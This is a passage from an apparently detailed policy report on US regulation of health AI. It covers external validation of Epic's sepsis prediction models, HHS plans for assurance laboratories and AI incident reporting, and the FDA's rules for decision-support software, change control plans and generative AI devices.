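| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The general formula for the last row, known as the positive predictive value, is:

share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

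Prevalence is the proportion of patients who have the condition. Both hospitals use identical software, but at the second one, six out of seven alerts will be false. To bring the share of correct alerts there back up to 47 per cent, the developer would have to raise specificity from 90 to about 98 per cent.

Developers often report a different figure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it does not depend directly on how common the condition is, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many false alarms to expect. The review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) therefore recommends measuring sensitivity and positive predictive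 value as well, at the score that will trigger an alert.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction tool became public two years before the order. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient to produce a risk score, and it recalculated the score every 15 minutes. Speed matters because each hour's delay in treating sepsis raises mortality by about 4 per cent, according to figures cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

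Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's past patients and published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63.

At a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 843 of the alerted patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. Many of the correct alerts added little, because doctors had often begun treatment in time without them. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to look into 38 alerted patients to find one of these.

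Epic's own tests at three sites had produced AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company disputed the Michigan findings. The Michigan study covered a single academic hospital, and the model might perform better elsewhere.

A later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022, found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

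The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, and 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside validations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools three studies with 922,754 patients and reports an AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7 per cent, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation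 between sites, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Epic's model of unplanned readmissions did better in the same review, with a pooled AUC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site.

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in November 2022, almost a year before Biden signed the order. The old model had used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. The new one combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients.

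Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had adjusted the model locally before switching it on. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose the alert score at each site that would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | AUC | Sepsis rate | Alert score | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
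|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. The old model, running silently in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. They found no sign that it worked disproportionately worse for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group.

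The Oregon and Ohio rows show the effect of prevalence in real data. The model was better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Ohio than in Oregon, but its alerts at MetroHealth were right less often because sepsis was much rarer there. The alert score matters too, because a hospital that copied Emory's setting of 37 when it needed Michigan's 14 would miss many of the patients it wanted to catch.

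The 60 per cent sensitivity figure also overstates how well the tool works. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to about 42 per cent.

Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

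Wong and colleagues also faced the difficulty of judging a model already in use. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help create the case it had predicted and make the model look better than it was. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which is some reassurance. The researchers did not test whether the new alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

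### What became of the assurance strategy

HHS had until 27 April 2024 to start work on assurance. On 29 April, the White House announced that HHS had developed a strategy for the safety and effectiveness of health AI, with frameworks for testing and evaluation. HHS does not appear to have published the strategy as a separate document, so hospitals and developers had nothing to apply.

The Task Force made the fuller public statement in HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025). The plan lists five properties of good health AI under the acronym FAVES: fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. "Valid" means that outputs have proved accurate in both internal and external data, and "effective" means that the tool has shown benefits in real-world conditions. The Epic models show why a department might want to require both. The first version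 fell short on external data, and a good AUC for the second does not establish that it benefits patients.

HHS wrote that providers hesitated to adopt AI without knowing whether an appropriate body had vetted it. It added that some tools might undergo no regulatory review, validation or testing because they fell outside the legal definition of a medical device. Its examples were software that predicts missed appointments and algorithms that insurers use to decide whether to approve treatment in advance.

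HHS's proposals were mostly intentions. It planned to write guidelines on piloting AI before full use, and recommended minimum standards for judging a tool's risk. It would "explore" whether Medicare and other federal programmes could require or encourage hospitals to set up committees to review their AI. It might also consider making rules to support a national system of quality assurance. The chapter on health care delivery listed only one HHS action under external evaluation and monitoring, ONC's disclosure rule for record software. That rule did not require anyone to show that a tool worked at a particular hospital.

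The plan was not binding. A disclaimer near the front states that it does not modify or interpret any legal requirement, is not FDA guidance, and creates no rights or obligations for the public. HHS was also careless with its sepsis example. It wrote that an algorithm had identified sepsis in only 7 per cent of the patient population, as though this showed that it had missed cases. If HHS meant the Epic model, 7 per cent was the share of hospital stays in which sepsis actually occurred.

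Trump revoked the order ten days after HHS released the plan. Three days later, in another order, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. On 4 December 2025 HHS published a new AI strategy. The Congressional Research Service describes its aims as department-wide infrastructure, faster innovation and security. HHS says it wants to use AI to "maximize Departmental effectiveness" and help advance health, in line with Trump's orders. The strategy appears to have replaced the January plan in practice. HHS did not need to repeal that plan because it was not binding.

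### The proposal for assurance laboratories

HHS anticipated a joint public and private approach to testing health algorithms, because there were too many for it to test them all itself and their performance depended too much on local conditions. It cited an article in the medical journal *JAMA* that proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". Nigam Shah of Stanford wrote the article around the turn of 2024 with co-authors who included senior officials from the FDA and ONC.

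Under this proposal, a developer would submit a model to an independent laboratory with access to patient records from many hospitals. The laboratory would run the model on data the developer had never seen, then report how well it performed overall and in different groups of patients. Hospitals could consult the report before buying the model. Laboratories might also help hospitals monitor models already in use.

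The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private association of health care organisations and technology developers, set out to organise such a network. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS' new AI strategic plan promises increased guidance and funding* reports that Andrea Palm, then Deputy Secretary of HHS, promised federal support for a network before the plan came out. Under the plan, which was more cautious, HHS would explore ways to encourage audits by certified bodies free from conflicts of interest, and would support private efforts "when and where appropriate".

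Critics doubted that the laboratories would be independent. CHAI's members include large hospital systems and technology companies that build health AI themselves, so a laboratory might end up judging a competitor's or partner's product. A developer that pays for its own test also has a reason to choose a lenient laboratory. In 2024, Republican members of Congress raised concerns about conflicts of interest to federal health officials. CHAI responded with draft certification rules under which laboratories would disclose their ties to developers. HHS's phrase "free from conflict of interest" set a higher standard, because disclosure would help hospitals discount suspicious reports but would not remove the incentive to write them.

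The same critics feared that large firms would shape the tests to suit their own products and that small firms would struggle to pay the fees. Supporters of shared testing can answer that large firms already have an advantage. A start-up without a recognised test result has to prove itself to each hospital separately, and a cautious hospital may choose the model that comes with its record system. Which effect is stronger would depend largely on the price of a test and on whether hospitals or regulators required one.

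The hardest objection to answer is that laboratory testing cannot show how a tool will perform on a particular hospital's wards. Michigan and Emory needed different alert scores for the second Epic model, so no single certificate could have given both the right one. Wong and colleagues tested that model at four health systems and still advise every hospital to validate it locally.

A laboratory with varied data could still report the range of results and identify the kinds of hospital with the worst results. It could also screen out tools that fail nearly everywhere, which would help small hospitals that lack the staff or patient numbers for their own study. Laboratory testing makes sense as a filter before local testing, but using it to replace local testing would repeat the mistake hospitals made with Epic's three test sites.

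CHAI lost its federal backing after the change of administration. In October 2025 Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill told *Politico* that the coalition did not speak for HHS. CHAI has since worked more through voluntary guidance, including a document with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. URAC, another accrediting body, has started its own programme for health AI. HHS does not require hospitals to buy only laboratory-tested models. At a conference panel in March 2026, a speaker said that without guardrails, vetting AI for safety ultimately fell to health care providers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

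### Confidential reports and the AI safety programme

Testing will not catch every fault, so Biden also wanted a way to learn from errors. The programme under section 8(b)(iv) was to work with Patient Safety Organizations. AHRQ lists these organizations, and hospitals can report errors to them in confidence.

Congress created this system in 2005 because patients' lawyers could seek the documents from a hospital's investigation of its own mistake, which gave managers a reason to write down as little as possible. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, an analysis that a hospital prepares for a Patient Safety Organization becomes "patient safety work product", which the law keeps confidential and out of court, with some exceptions. The law does not protect the patient's ordinary medical record in this way. If a sepsis alert failed, the family's lawyer could still obtain the chart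 but usually not the hospital's confidential discussion of why the alert failed.

Patient Safety Organizations can send reports to a national collection, the Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD), once anything that would identify the people or institutions involved has been removed. AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?* explains that the reports must follow the agency's Common Formats, shared definitions and forms that make events from different hospitals comparable.

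Biden's order asked for a common framework for identifying clinical errors resulting from AI, and for "specifications for a central tracking repository" of incidents that caused harm. HHS was then to analyse the data and send informal advice to providers. HHS had to specify the repository, but the order did not expressly require it to be running by the deadline of 29 October 2024.

AHRQ was still asking for ideas after the deadline. The Federal Register's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024) announced an online meeting for 15 November, where participants could give "input on the future of the program". The agenda included a speaker from CHAI and recent analyses of AI-related events from the national database.

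AHRQ relied on its existing system. In the January 2025 plan, HHS wrote that the Common Formats provided a basis for recording AI errors and that AHRQ could improve the formats. AHRQ had searched the national database to see how well it captured such events, and had discussed AI with Patient Safety Organizations. HHS's long-term priorities included using the database as the "central tracking repository". The department had arguably set up a programme, but it did not yet have a working national register of harm from AI.

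Little has been published since then. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* lists three analyses of the database, but none includes a count of errors caused by AI. Two use AI to read reports. In the latest, AHRQ used AI to read 57,234 hospital reports that did not fit any standard event type.

The database was a weak foundation in any case. According to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards*, the 1.1 million records used for its first dashboards, published in 2019, came from only about 15 per cent of listed Patient Safety Organizations. The HHS Office of Inspector General later criticised the programme for not making full use of newer technologies that could help overcome the database's problems. The office also recommended aligning the programme with the department's other patient safety work and clarifying how HHS protects the data. AHRQ agreed with all the recommendations.

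### Whose error is it?

Suppose a program suggests too high a dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys, a tired doctor accepts it, and the patient bleeds. The hospital could record a prescribing error, because the doctor signed the order. It could blame the developer for a model that handled kidney disease badly. Or it could find that the program never received the latest kidney test because its technicians had connected the program to the wrong data field. All three explanations may be true, and each problem would need a different remedy.

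The order referred to "clinical errors resulting from AI", which suggests that the AI's contribution can be separated from everything else. In the plan, HHS divided AI-related harm between incorrect actions by a tool and incorrect use of a tool by staff. The doctor in the example fits neither category neatly, because the tool took no action and its makers expected doctors to accept plausible suggestions. To help people learn from errors, a better report would record what the program recommended, what information it had, what the doctor saw and what the doctor then did, leaving investigators to consider blame afterwards.

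A missed alert is harder to report than bad advice. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, nurses may never know that it assessed the patient. Even if they find out, the missed alert may have made no difference because a doctor had already started antibiotics. An investigator has to ask what would have happened with a working model, or with no model. HHS noted that legal cases are also harder because developers keep updating their models, so an investigator may be unable to recreate the version that gave the advice. The same problem applies to hospital inquiries.

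### What the incident reports contain

Pennsylvania has a statewide system for reporting patient safety events. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) examined a limited sample of these reports and found that AI had more often detected or prevented a problem than caused one. In several reports, software spotted a significant finding on a scan that a human reader had missed. In others, programs correctly predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff could not always arrive in time to prevent a fall.

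In a few cases, AI had contributed to the event. One program misread an image. Another, attached to a monitoring device, sent so many notifications that staff were reportedly slow to notice an urgent one. The Patient Safety Authority gave no totals and warned that the low number of harmful events might reflect poor detection. Staff may not know that a device contains AI, or may not mention it in the report. They may also follow a bad recommendation and discover the mistake much later. The agency now asks hospitals to write "AI" in the description and to name the software.

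In a 2024 article that the Pennsylvania agency cites, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 safety reports that the FDA had received about devices with AI. They judged that 108 (25 per cent) were potentially related to the AI and that another 148 (34 per cent) contained too little information to decide. The true share in their sample could therefore be as high as 60 per cent, or below 25 per cent if some of the potential cases had other causes. They could not calculate an error rate because they had no count of how often clinicians had used the devices. FDA device reports also leave out most of the hospital software that is not a medical device.

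The inspector general found in July 2025 that fewer than 5 per cent of medical errors reach the systems designed to learn from them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Honor of Patient Safety Day, Four Recommendations to Improve Healthcare Outcomes*. Hospitals had missed half of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. An error in which AI played a hidden part is probably even less likely to be reported.

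Private organisations have started to collect the information that Biden wanted HHS to gather. In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical products, opened its reporting network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI, and it is asking providers across the country to send in reports. ECRI had surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 per cent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey is small and relies on what respondents happened to hear about, so it does not measure how common such errors are.

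## Medical devices and drug development under the FDA

The FDA is the only part of HHS that can keep health software off the market until its maker supplies evidence that it is safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this power covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Because that definition is set by statute, Biden could set the FDA's priorities but could not add products to its jurisdiction. None of the order's health tasks told the FDA to change how it reviews devices, and the only task specific to the FDA's field, section 8(b)(v), was about drugs.

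### When software is a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's intent matters more than the technology. For example, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, the FDA probably would not regulate a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes, but if the program also suggested diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions.

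In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device. The act excluded software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded clinical decision support software, which helps professionals make decisions about a patient's care, if the software meets four criteria.

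The FDA sorts the remaining devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices have been placed in the moderate-risk class, where a company usually files a "510(k)" notification to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests. High-risk devices need full premarket approval with clinical evidence. A novel device of low or moderate risk can use a third route, called de novo.

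### The four criteria for decision support

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four criteria to qualify.

The first criterion is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system. The FDA uses "pattern" to mean repeated measurements. A single laboratory glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two, and it counts five successive heartbeat intervals and hourly readings of pulse and oxygen as patterns.

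Second, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, treatment guidelines or published studies. The FDA wants well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance. A calculator that estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking and blood pressure can meet this requirement. The same calculator becomes subject to oversight if it adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction.

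The third criterion requires the software to support or advise a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. Even a ranked list of treatment options qualifies. Nurses and pharmacists count as professionals, but patients and their families do not, so decision support written for patients does not qualify.

Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. The FDA recommends that developers state who the tool is for, list its inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and warn the user when a patient's data are missing. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions does not meet this requirement, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the advice. The agency also gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It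 counts as a device even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, partly because the doctor cannot tell which facts from the record it used.

### Three products under the criteria

| Criterion | Tool that reads scans | Sepsis score shown to a nurse | Chatbot that drafts a treatment plan for a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Fails | Fails if it analyses frequent vital signs | Passes if it reads only notes and single results |
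| Medical information | Fails | Passes for notes and single results | Passes if its sources are accepted ones |
| Advises without directing | Fails if it gives a diagnosis | Fails | Passes if it offers options |
| Professional can check the basis | Cannot rescue it | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Doubtful |
| Result | Device | Device | Depends on the design |

Software that reads scans is regulated as a device because it fails the first criterion for exemption, however well its output is explained. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that works only from the radiologist's written findings to draft a summary and a recommendation, provided the radiologist finalises the text. If the software also measures something on the scan, it is a device that the FDA will oversee.

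The FDA still lists sepsis alarms as devices, as it did in 2022. Replacing the alarm with a displayed number probably would not change that result. Similarly, the agency treats a prediction of heart trouble within the next 24 hours as a device function, but does not regulate a similar prediction about the more distant future. A score that tells a nurse which patients may develop sepsis tonight is just as urgent. Many such scores also use repeated vital sign measurements, which makes their input a pattern.

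The chatbot is harder to classify. The FDA describes a program that writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if the plan is the only clinically appropriate one, the program meets the other criteria, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. If the program also analysed a brain scan, it would be subject to oversight.

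A chatbot built on a large language model may still fail the fourth criterion. Its developer may not know which texts shaped a particular sentence, and the model may produce a differently worded explanation each time. A version that ties each recommendation to a named guideline and to the facts it took from the record has a much better case for meeting the criterion. The developer decides whether the product meets it without first asking the FDA, and risks the agency later disagreeing.

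Congress allowed the HHS Secretary to bring exempt software back under FDA device regulation if the Secretary finds that a software function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must do this through a final order, after notice and public comment. Biden did not ask HHS to use this power.

### Authorising updates in advance

The FDA traditionally reviews one version of a device and expects it to stay much the same. A significant change usually requires a new submission. This process suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its developer wants to retrain every few months.

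The agency proposed a remedy in 2019 called the predetermined change control plan. In its first submission, the developer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes later without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into the statute in December 2022, on condition that the changed device remains safe and effective.

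Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans, with a sensitivity of 92 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It expects to retrain the model each year on scans from makes of scanner that were missing from its original data. Its plan would have three parts:

- a description of the modification, which is retraining on new scanners for the same purpose and the same kind of patient;
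- a protocol, under which the company tests each new version on 1,500 fresh scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and releases it only if it matches the old accuracy overall and keeps sensitivity above 88 per cent on every make of scanner;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits of retraining against its risks, such as doing worse on older machines.

If the retrained model reaches 94 per cent sensitivity overall but only 85 per cent on one make, the company cannot release it under the plan. If it passes every test, the company can release it and tell users what has changed. Training the software to detect blocked arteries as well would give it a new use, which would require a new submission.

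*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains the later version of the FDA's guidance, including what a plan must contain, how the FDA reviews one under each route to market, and when a change still needs a new application.

The order deserves little credit for predetermined change control plans. The FDA had issued draft guidance on them in April 2023. On 12 October 2023, more than two weeks before Biden signed the order, RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the final version was on the agency's priority list for the coming year. The FDA finalised the guidance on 4 December 2024 in a form largely consistent with the draft, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The agency reissued it in August 2025, under Trump, and it remains final.

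Developers of adaptive models can still complain that the system is too slow. A plan works only for changes that the company can foresee and describe. A firm that builds its product on another company's language model may not know what the next version will be like, let alone how to write a test for it in advance. The FDA insists on specifics because it would otherwise be authorising software that neither it nor the developer has seen. That is a good reason for changes that could affect a diagnosis, but it leaves the products that change fastest with the most paperwork.

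### The January 2025 draft on AI device software

The FDA published much broader draft guidance two weeks before Trump revoked the order. The 67-page document covers an AI device's whole life cycle, from design and data to the user interface and later monitoring (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It also shows developers how to organize the documents in a submission.

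Only 48 comments had arrived when the comment period closed in April 2025. According to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, some commenters objected to the scope and asked whether the guidance should cover only advanced kinds of AI. The scope matters because a simple fitted formula and a large neural network can both count as AI, but their risks of unexpected behaviour differ greatly.

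The draft remained in place after the change of administration, but the FDA has been slow to finalize it. For fiscal year 2026, the FDA put it on the "B-list" of documents to finish if resources allowed. On 1 October 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). As of December 2026, it still appears to be a draft, nearly two years after publication.

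### The January 2026 revision on decision support

The FDA's September 2022 interpretation of the decision-support exemption was unpopular with industry. In *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, McCarty (2026) wrote that it "set a dismal record for pushback". The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment, as the National Law Review noted, and issued another version on 29 January, which is final and in use.

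The four criteria have not changed, because Congress wrote them. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA generally treated software with such a specific output, including a risk score for a particular disease, as failing the third criterion. The agency still holds that this software fails, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

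In many of the new guidance's examples, whether the FDA oversees a program depends on how urgent the decision is. The FDA will not oversee a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant for use in planning, but it will oversee one that predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements and prompts staff to act. Similarly, it will oversee programs that sort patients into a course of care for back pain after an accident, but not for chronic back pain.

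Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many existing policies remain. Covington is right about sepsis alarms and scan readers, but the change is substantial for a program that recommends a single antibiotic.

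The FDA has promised not to enforce the law against these products but has not declared them exempt, so a later commissioner could easily withdraw the promise by issuing new guidance.

The best argument that the revision is too permissive comes from the FDA's account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because no prompt appeared. The agency notes that the bias grows when time is short, and uses this to justify its strict policy on urgent decisions. But a family doctor with a full waiting room may also accept a single plausible recommendation without checking it. The company selling the software also makes the initial decision about whether its recommendation is the only appropriate one.

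Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, defended the revision by saying that the agency must adapt to the times and be proactive with its guidance, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. A more specific argument for the revision is that if the FDA insists on a list of options where medicine offers only one good one, developers will pad the list with bad ones, and patients will be no safer. This argument is sound where the right answer is well established, but less convincing where a developer has not considered the alternatives.

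Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, thinks the device law is a poor fit for some decision support tools. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports his proposal that Congress write a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. These models would still be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

### How many devices, and how well tested

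The FDA's public list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. A Chinese-language news report of 5 December, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), still gives the total as more than 1,600. The earliest device dates from 1995. MedTech Dive found from the same FDA list that the agency authorised a record 331 devices in 2025. The list is not exhaustive, and the FDA sometimes adds older devices to it, so year-on-year differences are only a rough measure of new authorisations.

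Hospitals that want to know how a company tested its device usually start with the summary that the FDA publishes after authorisation, but these summaries often leave out basic facts. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 in a 2024 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. Only 3.6 per cent of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6 per cent did not give their ages. Only 46.1 per cent contained detailed performance results.

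A larger 2025 review by Daniel Windecker and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* covered 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56 per cent of the devices and explicitly stated that there had been none for 24 per cent. Of the reported studies, 29 per cent gave results by sex.

When a device's public summary leaves out details of its testing, a hospital with many elderly patients often cannot tell whether the device was tested on similar patients. That testing may still have been done, because the FDA's reviewers see confidential files that the public does not.

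Trials of these devices are even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and only three had evaluated outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

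Radiology has the weakest trial record of any major specialty. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a co-author said that 0.3 per cent of authorised radiology tools had registered trials. Radiology accounts for more than three-quarters of the devices, so 0.3 per cent is about three tools out of more than a thousand.

These figures need careful interpretation because a search can miss trials that use a different product name, and not every device needs a trial with deaths as its endpoint. If software measures the size of a nodule as accurately as a radiologist does, a good accuracy study may be enough. The case for trials is stronger for tools that change what doctors do, because an accurate alert can still fail to help anyone. The 510(k) route seldom requires such trials, since a company has to show that its device resembles an earlier one,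 which may never have had one either.

### Monitoring devices already in use

Critics of the device law want the FDA to have more power over devices after they are sold. In a 2024 report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it would need to oversee AI devices well. Congress then gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of the agency's 2026 budget to assess whether it had enough authority to monitor how these devices perform in use. Others think the existing law is adequate and even lets the FDA loosen some requirements. The FDA can exempt types of moderate-risk devices from premarket notification, and it has considered doing so for several kinds of AI in radiology.

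The FDA cannot easily demand data on how AI devices perform in American hospitals, so it is paying for them. 康 reports that the agency has hired ECRI, the nonprofit that also collects reports of AI errors, to track the devices' performance. Participating hospitals are to supply 12 months of data, and ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and publish the results on a dashboard. The 2023 order had asked for oversight of AI performance against real-world data. This contract, almost two years after the order was revoked, is the closest the FDA has come to such oversight, and it depends on hospitals volunteering.

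### Generative AI devices

The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist. It came closest in March 2026, when it gave an app for patients from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review. The chatbots that many doctors use are therefore on the market without FDA authorisation as medical devices.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI medical devices. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA (2026) wrote in its announcement that these devices may pose risks that older software and AI devices do not, because they can invent facts and may behave differently from one setting to another.

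The paper grades risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. A chatbot that explains a leaflet to a patient would score low on both, while a system that orders a drug by itself would score high on both. A drafting tool could do serious harm, but it acts with little independence if a doctor must approve every line.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that a framework badly calibrated in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want to abandon the device model and regulate these systems more like doctors or nurses. That would suit chatbots because no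 test can cover every question a patient might ask, but licensing works partly because doctors can lose their licence and livelihood, a deterrent that doesn't apply to a chatbot. The FDA plans to issue draft guidance by the autumn of 2027.

### The strategy for drug development

The FDA encounters AI differently in drug development, where a company may use a model to choose patients for a trial but sell only the drug. The FDA sees the model's output as part of the evidence about the drug, and its leverage is its power to halt a trial or refuse an application. More than 100 applications in 2021 already included some AI, according to *Harnessing the AI/ML in Drug and Biological Products Discovery and Development* (Mirakhori and Niazi, 2025).

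Section 8(b)(v) gave HHS until 29 October 2024 to develop a strategy for regulating these uses. The strategy had to:

- set out objectives and principles for each phase of drug development;
- identify where new rules, guidance or legislation might be necessary;
- work out the budget, staff and partnerships required;
- consider any risks that emerged from the order's work on large models.

Biden told HHS to develop the strategy but did not require it to publish one, and the department does not appear to have released it as a separate document. The closest published document is the chapter on medical products in HHS's strategic plan, which came out ten weeks after the deadline.

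The FDA began its own work before the order, publishing a discussion paper in May 2023. On 6 August 2024 it held a workshop with the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership that tries to improve how researchers run trials. Speakers stressed transparency, data quality and fairness. Mirakhori and Niazi thought the workshop did not fully address bias and privacy, and they wanted more specific advice from regulators on errors in data.

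### Seven steps to a credible model

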